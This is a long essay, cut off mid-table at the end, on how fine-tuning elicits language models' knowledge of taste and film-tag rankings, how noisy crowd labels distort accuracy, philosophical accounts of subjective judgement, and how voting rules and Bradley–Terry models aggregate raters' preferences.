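Llama3-8B scored at chance on taste before fine-tuning, mostly because it couldn't yet answer questions in this form. It was also near chance on almost everything else. When asked which of two objects was bigger, it scored 58.8% before fine-tuning and 94.0% after training on the ten largest Wikidata features. Those features, such as the lengths of rivers and the birthdays of Londoners, can't have taught it the sizes of everyday objects.

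*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for numbers, such as the length of the Danube, and for comparisons, such as whether the Danube is longer than the Nile. The rankings implied by the models' own numbers were consistently more accurate than their direct comparisons. When comparing, the models often relied on shortcuts instead, such as picking the more famous item or the one in a particular position. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it tended to pick. A small model can therefore get comparisons wrong even when its own numbers give the right order. Fine-tuning may help partly by reducing reliance on these shortcuts, although the study didn't test that.

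Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for this knowledge in models that had not been fine-tuned for the purpose. They gave the models descriptions of colours, musical tones, tastes and emotions, and compared the distances between the resulting hidden states with people's judgements of similarity. In Llama3-8B, the colours formed a circle much like the human colour wheel. In Gemma-7B, the tastes had roughly the right overall arrangement, but the match for individual pairs was weaker and noisier. For most of these domains, the structure was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the last. Kumar and colleagues' classifier reads the final hidden state, so fine-tuning may work partly by carrying information from the middle layers to the last.

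*The Grounding Gap* found something similar for ratings of words. Its researchers asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as colour, touch and emotion. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated ceiling of 0.87. Larger models generally did better, and the models did worst on the sensory dimensions. Inside two smaller models, the researchers also found patterns of activity that followed the human ratings, in some cases more closely than the models' own answers did, so these models evidently had some knowledge that their answers didn't reflect.

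A more formal way to separate drawing out from teaching is to ask how much information a model needs from its training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define a quantity for this:

EDL = Σℓᵢ − nL.

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on training example i just before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL measures how much the model learned that helps on new examples. If the labels are random, it learns nothing that helps, so EDL is about zero however long training lasts.

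A single example can be enough to teach a model which of its existing abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both reasonable answers to "What is 2 + 2?", and one example shows which kind is wanted. Learning a subject from scratch takes many examples, because the examples have to cover each part of it. A model learns the format of the answers early and quickly, which can look like a gain in ability.

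Experiments support the distinction. In *Bits That Count*, drawing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning. Nobody has run these tests on tag rankings. The 2024 study used the same large number of training steps throughout and didn't report how accuracy grew with the amount of data, so it doesn't show whether a few hundred comparisons would have been enough.

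Fine-tuning can also do more than bring out what a model already knows. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly they experience words through each sense and part of the body. For English words, the correlation between the model's pattern of word similarities and the human pattern rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, which means that much of the gain did not depend on the language. The words the model handled best before training were not the ones it handled best afterwards, and Wu and colleagues conclude that training reorganised its knowledge instead of improving everything evenly.

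They also found that the form of the task mattered, because a version trained on question answering improved only slightly at giving ratings. Kumar and colleagues trained and tested their pairwise models on the same form of question, so their results don't show that a model would also recommend better films in conversation.

The line between the two kinds of learning is blurred. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned code numbers for medical terms faster and more accurately when they had already partly learned them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself.

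The best explanation for the gains on food is still that fine-tuning draws out knowledge the model already has, because the tags contain nothing about food. This is a much weaker explanation for changes in the model's view of films, because the labels are about films and the model can simply learn that one particular rater gave *Scream* a 4 for "scary". The training may therefore also teach the model a few hundred raters' opinions of films.

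### Prototype embeddings

The 2025 sequel offers a better test of how much data is needed. Kumar and colleagues used the model's hidden states as embeddings instead of asking it questions. They took one embedding for a phrase like "food item banana" and another for "a very sweet food", a prototype of a sweet food. To score the banana's sweetness, they multiplied the two embeddings entry by entry and added up the results, with a higher total meaning a sweeter food. Because this gives every food a score instead of only a rank, it preserves the sizes of the gaps between foods, which their earlier method lost. Across all 590 foods, the scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the tasters' average sweetness ratings. Foods of middling sweetness were harder, and the model overestimated coffee with sugar and underestimated cola.

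Without fine-tuning the method barely worked, because the model placed descriptions such as "a very sweet food" in a different region from the names of actual foods. To bring them together, the researchers had GPT-4o generate lists of properties, checked them by hand, and trained on 123 of them. Each property, such as "long river", came with seven examples and four contrasting properties, such as "short river" and the deliberately irrelevant "small city". They could also train the model on rankings, using a loss that rewards putting two items in the right order.

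These are the average accuracies on taste for Llama3-8B, in percent:

| Training data | Pairwise method | Embedding method |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 51.2 | 53.5 |
| Rankings of rocks, smells and music | 56.6 | 66.2 |
| The same, plus tags, Wikidata and physical properties | 68.6 | 64.0 |
| 123 properties | – | 72.4 |
| 123 properties, plus rankings of rocks, smells and music | – | 72.6 |
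| 123 properties, plus all the rankings | – | 70.8 |

Adding tags, Wikidata and physical properties raised the pairwise method's score by 12 points and lowered the embedding method's by about 2. The researchers added all three together, so it is impossible to tell how much of either change came from the tags.

The 56.6% is surprising because the 2024 study suggested that perceptual or subjective training data was essential for the best results. Yet the pairwise model did worse on taste after training on 20 perceptual features from rocks, smells and music than it had the year before after training on 20 numerical features from Wikidata (64.5%). The comparison is rough, since the two studies may have used different test pairs, but it suggests that perceptual data alone is not enough and that covering many kinds of thing may matter more. Another possible reason is that the music data consists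 of titles of excerpts, and a small model may have no information about many of them.

The 123 properties did better than any set of rankings alone. They raised the embedding method's accuracy from 53.5% to 72.4%, and adding rankings made no reliable difference, except that it made the results for bitterness worse, according to the researchers' significance tests. Accuracy also peaked at around 100 to 150 properties and then fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was learning about taste from them. It seems much more likely that the training drew out knowledge the model already had. Crowd rankings can be useful training data, but they are not necessary for this method.

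Some of the model's accuracy comes from the words in food names. It overestimated how salty "radish with salt" is and how fatty "broccoli with cream" is, apparently because of single words in the names. The model still learned these associations before fine-tuning, but they reflect knowledge of words more than of food.

The sequel also tested GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, without fine-tuning. It scored 72.1% on film tags and 67.1% on book tags. It scored 81.0% and 89.4% on the two halves of the Wikidata set, and 98.2% and 97.0% on the size and height of objects. Mass was the exception among the factual features, at 64.5%. Llama3-8B with prototype embeddings came close to GPT-4.1 on film tags, at 71.1%, but was far behind on most of the factual features.

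### How wrong labels hide accuracy

One reason for the low scores on tags could be that the models are right and the labels are wrong. A label is wrong here if it differs from the order that a very large number of raters would give on average.

Suppose a model agrees with that order on a share a of pairs, and a share e of the labels are wrong at random. The model matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong, so

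observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If 25% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 70% against those labels (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), and a perfect model would score 75%.

Turning the formula around gives a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), which makes it possible to ask what GPT-4.1's 72.1% on film tags might mean:

| Share of wrong labels | Implied true accuracy |
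|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 86.8% |
| 25% | 94.2% |
| 27.9% | 100% |

If the assumptions hold, at most about 28% of the film labels are wrong, because no model could have scored so well if more were. The true share could be anywhere below that, so the same score could come from a mediocre model or an excellent one.

Some of the mistakes that Kumar and colleagues list for Llama2-13B look more like mistakes in the labels. The model ranked *Scream* and *Dawn of the Dead* far higher for "scary" than the tag ratings did, and *Slumdog Millionaire* and *Super Size Me*, a documentary about eating at McDonald's, far lower. It also ranked *The Original Kings of Comedy*, a film of stand-up performances, higher for "funny" than the ratings did. Many people would agree with the model on all of these. Most items had only one rater, so a single unusual score could explain each mismatch.

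But wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation. GPT-4.1's average on taste was slightly below the best embedding model's 72.7%, and about the same as its result on film tags, even though a trained panel produced the taste labels. Features like these may be hard for models. Collecting another ten ratings for each of a few hundred film pairs would largely settle the question.

The correction also assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly, but most of them probably involve films that are close together, which are also the pairs that models find hardest. For example, the model and the labels might both always be right on an easy half of the pairs, while on the other half the model is right 80% of the time and the labels are right 50% of the time. Overall, the model is right on 90% of pairs and 25% of labels are wrong, as before, but the model's observed accuracy is now 75%. The formula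 then gives an estimated true accuracy of 100%, which is 10 points too high.

### What wrong labels do to training

Wrong labels do less damage in training than in testing if they are random. Suppose the model sees many comparisons like *The Shining* against *School of Rock*, and a quarter of the labels are reversed. The loss is lowest when the model gives *The Shining* a probability of 75% instead of 100%, so the model becomes less confident but still picks the right film. This holds at any error rate below 50%, even if the rate differs from pair to pair. Pointwise scores also keep the right order if the error rate is the same for every pair and the training compares all pairs equally often.

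Training takes more data when some labels are wrong. If a share e of the labels is wrong, each label carries only 1 − 2e of its original signal, and the number of labels needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². When 25% are wrong, the signal is halved and the model needs about four times as many labels.

This result depends on the errors being independent, and in the tag data they are not. Each of the 82 films in the "scary" list is in 81 possible comparisons. If the only person who rated *School of Rock* clicked 5 instead of 1, nearly all of its comparisons would be wrong, and in the same direction. A model that trains on them repeatedly will learn that *School of Rock* is one of the scariest films in the list. That error matters a great deal to someone using the model to choose a film, but little for transfer to unrelated questions, such as whether chicken is saltier than bananas.

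The order can also be wrong when most labels for a certain kind of pair are biased in the same direction. If most of the people who rated ghost films for "scary" are horror fans who find them tamer than the wider public does, the model will learn the fans' order.

Errors that follow a recognisable pattern are the most likely to spread beyond the films in the training data. If raters tend to score comedies they enjoyed as funnier, a model can learn that good comedies are funny and apply this to films that nobody rated. A more general pattern, such as "the better-liked item has more of the feature", could carry over to books or food. Neither study by Kumar and colleagues checked for this. One test would be whether tag training makes a model more likely to choose the popular item in pairs where the less popular one is the right answer.

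## Whether a subjective ranking can be right or wrong

The estimate that at most 28% of the film labels are wrong relies on defining the right order as the average order of a very large crowd. This definition fails for the height of towers, because a large crowd can be wrong about which of two towers is taller. It is more appealing for "funny", but it still assumes an answer to the old philosophical question of what people claim when they call one film funnier than another.

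Suppose a viewer says that *Airplane!* is funnier than *Annie Hall*. She might be describing a quality of the films that some people detect better than others. She might mean that *Airplane!* tends to amuse people more. Or she might be speaking from her own point of view, in which case someone with a different sense of humour could disagree and be just as right. A majority ranking is evidence of something different under each interpretation.

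### A standard that good judges detect

The classic defence of a standard is Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume points out that when works differ greatly in quality, nobody accepts every ranking of them as right. Anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton would sound as absurd as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife. Hume is answering the view that "all sentiment is right" because a feeling, unlike a belief about the world, refers to nothing outside itself that could make it false. On that view, arguing about beauty is as pointless as arguing about whether something is really sweet or bitter.

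According to Hume, works have qualities that naturally produce certain feelings, and some people notice these qualities better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One finds it good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other notices a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is empty and an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

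Hume thinks most people are poor judges. A good judge needs good sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works and freedom from prejudice, and the joint verdict of such judges is the standard of taste. But we have to find these judges first, and if we recognise them by their liking for good works, the argument is circular. Hume answers that whether someone is practised or prejudiced is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other. That seems right for practice but is less convincing for fine perception, because films rarely offer a check like the one in Hume's story, where a key on a leather strap at the bottom of a wine barrel confirms two tasters' reports of iron and leather.

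Hume also accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault, because they come from temperament or culture. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. He also says that comedy does not transfer easily between ages or nations. His standard is therefore weaker for judging what is "funny" than the wine story suggests.

Another objection concerns how people use the word "tasty". MacFarlane (2012), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, observes that people call a food tasty if they have tried it and like it. If tastiness were a quality that some people detect and others miss, judging this way would be reckless, since everyone knows that tastes differ. People who disagree about whether something is red or salty start to doubt the lighting or their own senses, but disagreeing about whether it is tasty doesn't usually make them hesitate. MacFarlane imagines Sam, who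 is starting a course on apples that he knows will completely change his taste. If the teacher asks on the first day which of four apples is tastiest, Sam will simply answer. If he thought of tastiness as something that trained judges detect, he ought to wait until the end of the course.

A defender of Hume could reply that people are often overconfident about things they are bad at. MacFarlane discusses a study in which the students who scored lowest on a grammar test placed themselves, on average, at the 60th percentile, and seeing other students' answers didn't correct their estimates. But he finds it hard to believe that most people are this unreliable about "tasty", a word they learned as children from hearing it applied to food they enjoyed. The philosopher Alex Davies also questions the argument by describing a setting in which speakers do not follow MacFarlane's rule for "not tasty".

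### The response of a population

Hume also compares beauty to colour. We call an object's true colour the one it appears to have in daylight to a healthy eye, even if colour exists only in the mind. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if having it consists in tending to produce a certain response in certain people under certain conditions. On this view, one film is scarier than another if it tends to frighten ordinary attentive viewers more. A population's average response determines which film is scarier for that population, so expert judges aren't needed.

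This view still allows individuals to be wrong. MacFarlane notes that a colour-blind person who calls a green fruit red is making a mistake, and someone who never feels fear could be equally mistaken about *The Shining*. The view also explains why "It's a scary film, but it didn't scare me" makes sense. However, it requires choosing a population. A film can be scary for eight-year-olds but not for adults, so a ranking by scariness is incomplete until someone specifies who the films are scary for.

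The main objection is that people don't treat their own judgements as claims about the average. In *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, Lasersohn (2005) imagines that Mary has disliked a roller coaster ride, and John will not convince her that it is fun by showing her a survey. John enjoys cataloguing his paper clip collection, and can call this fun even though he knows that nobody else would enjoy it. Someone can sensibly say "This is fun, but most people would hate it", which would be a contradiction if "fun" meant fun for people in general.

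The objection seems stronger for some film tags than for others. "It's hilarious, but most people wouldn't laugh" sounds fine, while "It's terrifying, but it wouldn't frighten most people" sounds odder. This suggests that calling a film scary is closer to a claim about viewers in general than calling it funny is.

Narrowing the population to the people in the conversation does not help much. MacFarlane gives the example of Sal, who tells Sam that some licorice is tasty. If Sal meant that it tastes good to both of them, he should take it back as soon as Sam says "yuck", but he probably won't. Anyone who later hears about the conversation could also disagree, so the group would have to keep growing until Sal was making a claim about strangers whose tastes he knows nothing about.

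### Truth that varies from person to person

Reading "funny" as "funny to me" is a simple way to respect individual taste, but it can't explain how people disagree about what is funny. This reading is a form of contextualism, the view that what a word contributes to a claim depends on the context in which someone uses it, as with "I" or "local". If John says "I'm a doctor", Mary can't sensibly reply "No, I'm not a doctor", because both statements could be true. Lasersohn points out that "No, it isn't fun" should sound just as strange if this reading were right, but people say such things all the time. Calling something fun also isn't merely a way of expressing pleasure, like shouting "Whee!", because people can sensibly reply "That's not true" to "This is fun" but not to "Whee!".

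Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), defines the puzzling case precisely. A disagreement is faultless if one person believes a claim, another believes its denial, and neither has made a mistake. He then gives a short proof that this is impossible. Applied to the claim that *Airplane!* is funnier than *Annie Hall*, it runs as follows:

1. If the claim is true, the person who denies it believes something untrue.
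2. If the claim is not true, the person who accepts it believes something untrue.
3. Believing something untrue is a mistake.
4. Therefore one of them has made a mistake.

Anyone who accepts the proof has to say either that one of the two is wrong or that they don't really disagree. Kölbel instead revises step 3, so that being mistaken means believing something that is not true from one's own perspective. The claim can then be true from one viewer's perspective and false from another's. Lasersohn builds the same idea into formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning. He starts with a theory that evaluates a claim relative to a time and a possible world, and makes the evaluation relative to a person as well, so that the same claim can be true for John and false for Mary.

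In MacFarlane's version of relativism, whether a claim is true depends on who is assessing it, even if someone else made it. As a child he told his mother that fish sticks were tasty, and he now thinks he was wrong. *Précis of Assessment Sensitivity* says that contextualism and relativism usually agree about when people may make a claim, but disagree about when they must take it back. Suppose someone rated a comedy 5 for "funny" at fifteen and finds it tiresome at thirty. For a contextualist, the 5 is still true, because it was about what the rater found funny at fifteen. For MacFarlane, the rater should now withdraw it, even though there was nothing wrong with giving it at the time.

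Relativism also has difficulties. MacFarlane admits that we have no clear prior grasp of how a single assertion could be true as assessed from one context and false from another. Kölbel considers the philosopher Huw Price's argument that people bother to argue, and so learn from each other, because they assume that one side must be wrong. He replies that speakers of a sensible language would keep this assumption when they disagree about how many chairs are in a room and drop it when they disagree about whether chocolate ice cream is delicious. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that the kind of faultless disagreement found in matters of taste is compatible with realism. The way people disagree is therefore good evidence against reading "funny" as "funny to me", but weaker evidence for relativism in particular.

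### What ordinary people think

Some philosophers have tested whether people treat such judgements as having right answers. In a scenario from *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?* (Cova and Pain, 2012), Agathe and Ulrich hear a nightingale, and Agathe calls its song beautiful while Ulrich says it definitely isn't. Participants could answer that only one of them was right, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to call either right or wrong. Cova and colleagues (2019) put similar questions to more than 2,000 people in 19 countries, and only about 7% answered that one person was right and the other was not.

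These results count against the claim that Hume's standard is common sense, although the standard could exist without most people believing in it. They are less helpful for choosing between the other views. *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment* found signs that people think aesthetic judgements can be correct, but perhaps only relative to very specific circumstances. That is closer to relativism than to the view that no aesthetic judgement is correct or incorrect.

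Pietroiusti explains in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism* that these experiments were meant to test the assumption that ordinary people believe two conflicting judgements can't both be correct. People's beliefs about such judgements may not match how they argue. Someone could tick "both are right" on a questionnaire and then tell a friend that he is wrong about *Annie Hall*. The 2019 study was about aesthetic qualities like beauty, and people might answer differently about which film is scarier.

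### The Condorcet jury theorem

The best-known mathematical argument for trusting majorities comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out its assumptions. A group votes on two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than ½, and whether one person is right is independent of whether the others are. The theorem then shows that a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group than in a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and that its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For n raters,

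P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum covers every k above n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n.

Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time. With three raters, the probability that all are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, which makes 64.8% in total. Larger groups do much better:

| Raters | Probability of a correct majority |
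|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 11 | 75% |
| 101 | 98% |

Most items in the Tag Genome have only one rater per tag, so the top row applies to them. The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of 101 raters is right about 2% of the time.

A related theorem by Michael Morreau, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, applies to scores like the tag ratings from 1 to 5. If raters are independent and similar, adding more of them makes the median (the middle score when all are in order) ever more likely to be correct, provided that a rater's chances of scoring too high and too low differ by less than the chance of being exactly right. If the correct score is 3, for example, it is enough for raters to be exactly right 40% of the time, too high 35%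 and too low 25%. Films at either end of the scale are harder to score correctly. If the correct score is 5, nobody can score too high, so raters have to be exactly right more than half the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* calls the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. Hume accepts this assumption, at least where differences of temperament and culture don't interfere. But he thinks few people are good judges, so on difficult comparisons most raters may be right less than half the time, in which case adding more raters would make the majority less likely to be right. The prejudices of an age or country also affect many raters at once, which violates the assumption that they judge independently. The theorem would then favour polling Hume's critics instead of the public. But Hume expects the public to recognise good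 poetry eventually, so on his view a crowd's ranking of old films may be more reliable than its ranking of new ones.

If funniness is response-dependent, the theorem becomes a result about sampling. Suppose 60% of a population finds *Airplane!* funnier. A randomly chosen member then agrees with the population's majority 60% of the time by definition, and the majority of 101 randomly chosen members matches it about 98% of the time. This depends on choosing the raters at random from the whole population. If they all come from a group in which only 40% find *Airplane!* funnier, their majority matches the population's only about 2% of the time. The "scary" ratings may have this problem, because many of them probably come from horror fans.

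On a relativist view, there is no single correct answer for the majority to find, so Condorcet's theorem does not apply. Variants of the theorem cover cases in which each person votes on what is correct for them. Under similar assumptions, the majority then tends to choose the option that is correct for most people. But if 60% find *Airplane!* funnier and 40% find *Annie Hall* funnier, the majority ranking is false for the 40%.

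### When most raters share an error

People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake for the same reason. *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre* has a gruesome title and reputation but shows little blood. Raters who remember the reputation better than the film may all score it too high for "gory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes and describes a version of the theorem that allows for them.

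Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on three quarters of film pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them. Their average accuracy is 60% (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). If it were 60% on every pair, a majority of 101 raters would be right about 98% of the time. Instead, the majority is right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and almost none of the misleading ones, so it is right about 75% of the time overall. Adding more raters won't raise that figure. On the misleading pairs, a single rater would do better than the majority, since that rater is right 30% of the time.

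The votes don't show which pairs are misleading. Raters split about 70 to 30 on the misleading pairs and the others alike, so a researcher who treats agreement as a sign of quality will trust both equally. To find the errors, the researcher needs evidence other than the votes, such as how much blood is in the film when they watch it again.

How much shared error is possible depends on what the tag means. If "funny" means what amuses most people, the whole population can't be wrong about it under normal conditions, though hype or bad memory could still distort their scores. Relativists also accept that these judgments can be mistaken. Kölbel imagines someone who judges one actress prettier than another because he has forgotten what the other looks like, and could correct himself by looking at a picture.

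### Gory, funny and pretentious

Lasersohn contrasts "The chili contains pork" with "The chili is tasty". A diner might form either opinion by tasting, but only the first is about a matter of fact. Film tags range between these two, and ordinary language offers some rough tests for placing them. One is whether it makes sense to add "to me". MacFarlane notes that nobody says someone is "five feet tall to me". "Gory to me" is nearly as odd, while "funny to me" is fine. Another test is whether hearsay is enough. You can call a film gory because a friend told you so, but calling it hilarious suggests that you have seen it.

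| Kind of tag | Examples | What a rater mainly claims | What could settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely descriptive | "gory", "violent" | What the film contains | Watching it again |
| Reports a response | "scary", "funny" | How the film affects viewers | Asking viewers, once it is clear which ones |
| Evaluates | "pretentious", "boring" | That the film has a fault | Argument, if anything |

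The boundaries are blurred. People can disagree about whether slapstick counts as violence, and "boring" reports a response as well as a fault.

Hume's model works best for "gory", because how much blood a film shows is a fact about the film, like the key in the cask. Response-dependence gives the wrong result, since the films would be just as bloody if people got used to gore. Relativism does no better, because a viewer who underrates a film's gore after forgetting its bloodiest scene is mistaken. A majority ranking by careful raters is therefore evidence of how gory the films are, though the raters may share errors. For tags like this, Kumar and colleagues are too pessimistic when they warn that a model trained on the rankings can at best represent a majority opinion.

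The warning fits "funny" much better. Hume makes an exception for comedy, and on both of the other views, a majority ranking records what amuses most people. If "funny" means funny to the average viewer, someone in the minority who prefers *Annie Hall* is wrong about which film is funnier, though not about which one to watch. On a relativist view, that person is not wrong about either.

The survey question is also ambiguous. GroupLens asked how strongly a tag applied to a film, which for "funny" could mean how funny the rater found the film or how funny people generally find it. People easily switch between the two kinds of judgment. In MacFarlane's example, an adult can call a brand of baby food "really tasty" and mean that the baby likes it. Similarly, a parent who didn't laugh at a children's film might score it 5 for "funny" because the children laughed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy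 describes a similar ambiguity in elections, where some people may vote for whoever would best serve the public good and others for whoever would best satisfy citizens' preferences. If raters interpret the survey question differently, their average score doesn't clearly answer either version of it.

"Pretentious" is the hardest of the three tags. Hume noticed that everyone who speaks a language agrees that "affectation" is a fault, but that critics disagree about which particular works have it. Most people would agree that being pretentious is bad, but they apply the word to different films. Response-dependence seems wrong for this tag, because a difficult film could strike most viewers as pretentious and still achieve everything it attempts. Relativism fits the fact that these disputes persist, but it doesn't easily explain why people support their verdicts with reasons about the film, such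 as whether its obscure symbols mean anything.

Hume's account explains those reasons better. A viewer who has seen many slow, symbolic films can better distinguish depth from an imitation of it, so an inexperienced crowd could share an error. But experienced critics also disagree, and some of their disagreement may come from differences in temperament, which Hume considers blameless. A majority ranking for "pretentious" is good evidence of which films have that reputation, but much weaker evidence that they deserve it.

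## What a single ranking keeps of many opinions

Kumar and colleagues' warning about a "majority opinion" assumes that a group of raters has one. There are several ways to define it, and they can give different answers. Here are some invented scores for "funny":

| Film | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eve | Most common | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Airplane!* | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3.2 |
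| *Annie Hall* | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| *School of Rock* | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.6 |

*Airplane!* comes first by most common score, *Annie Hall* by median and *School of Rock* by mean.

We could instead use pairwise majority, which puts one film above another if most raters do. But three of the five raters put *Airplane!* above *Annie Hall*, three put *Annie Hall* above *School of Rock*, and three put *School of Rock* above *Airplane!*. This is a majority cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three majorities.

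The last method, the Borda count, adds up the comparisons each film wins across all raters. Here each film wins five of its ten comparisons, so all three tie.

These procedures are all aggregation rules, which turn many people's judgements into one ranking. They usually produce similar rankings when raters agree, so the choice of rule matters most for films that raters disagree about.

### Three films and a hundred raters

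Pairwise majority and the Borda count can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose 60 raters order three films A, B, C from funniest to least funny, and 40 order them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Raters for the first film | Raters for the second film |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60 | 40 |
| A or C | 60 | 40 |
| B or C | 100 | 0 |

A beats each of the other two films by 60 to 40 and is the first choice of most raters. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one a Condorcet winner. But the Borda count ranks films by the total number of comparisons they win. A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 100 = 140, and C wins 40 + 0 = 40, so B comes first.

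B does well under the Borda count because nobody ranks it last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. Critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones.

The Borda ranking is B, A, C, and not one of the hundred raters holds that opinion.

### What a Bradley–Terry model does

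Kumar and colleagues' pointwise method is a Bradley–Terry model (1952). Each film has a score w, and the probability that film a beats film b is σ(w(a) − w(b)). Training adjusts the scores to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible.

With equal numbers of each comparison from our hundred raters, the best scores are about 0.62 for B, 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C. The model therefore also puts B first. Its predictions differ from what the raters said:

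| Comparison | Share of raters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42% |
| A beats C | 60% | 78% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82% |

The model can't match all three shares because each film has only one score. B always beats C, which pulls B's score far above C's. A beats C only 60% of the time, which keeps A's score close to C's. Together, these two results put B above A, and the direct comparison between A and B isn't enough to reverse that order.

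There is also a short proof that the model must rank the films in the same order as the Borda count. When the scores fit the data best, each film's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For A, both columns add up to 120. If A had a higher score than B, the model would predict more wins for A, because A would be more likely to win their direct comparison and more likely than B to beat C. But B has more wins, so B must have the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

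Kumar and colleagues' pairwise method can produce a different ranking from the same raters. It doesn't have to give each film a single score, so it could learn that A beats B 60% of the time. If it answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 50%, A wins both its comparisons and comes first under either of their ways of building a ranking. Ranking options by how many majority contests they win is called the Copeland rule. In principle, then, choosing between the two methods also means choosing between aggregation rules, although Kumar and colleagues compared the methods only on accuracy.

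### Which comparisons the data contain

The Bradley–Terry ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare any other pair, A comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that this kind of dependence remains even with unlimited data.

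The researchers found the same problem in a real survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated how strongly Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four answers. The Borda count put the second most negative answer first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The most negative answer had the highest average strength of preference. The Borda winner changed when the researchers modestly changed how often each answer appeared in comparisons.

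Adding similar items can have the same effect. Suppose A has a sequel that everyone ranks immediately below it. A now wins 220 comparisons and B wins 180, so A comes first. A list that includes many sequels could therefore favour some films for reasons unrelated to how funny people find them. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to items with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

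Arrow's theorem shows that no rule for combining people's rankings into a group ranking avoids all such problems. Suppose there are three or more options, and the rule must work for any combination of rankings, place one option above another whenever everyone does, and order any two options using only how people order those two. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the only rules that meet these conditions always copy the same person's ranking. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to training AI systems on human feedback. The theorem doesn't apply to averaging scores, because scores contain more information than rankings, but averaging requires Ana's 4 to mean the same as Carl's 4.

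### Raters as hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of the Borda result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but that the model can't see, such as who the rater is. If p(a, b) is the probability that a rater drawn at random puts a above b, they define the Borda count of a as

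BC(a) = (1/n) Σ p(a, b),

where n is the number of items and the sum covers all the items b. Their theorem states that a trained Bradley–Terry model gives a a higher score than b exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give every item any score, regardless of the scores of the others. A language model doesn't meet this last condition, because changing its parameters to raise the score of one film usually affects the scores of similar films too. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model limited to certain scoring formulas may rank b above a even if every rater prefers a, which the Borda count would never do. The theorem is therefore only an approximate guide to what happens in a fine-tuned language model.

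Siththaranjan and colleagues also compare the Borda count with the average strength of people's preferences. The two give the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to each item independently. This assumption is reasonable when raters agree about the films but make careless mistakes, and poor when some films divide people and others don't.

In general, no method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons. The three films show why. Here are two ways the same hundred raters might feel, with invented scores out of 10:

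| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
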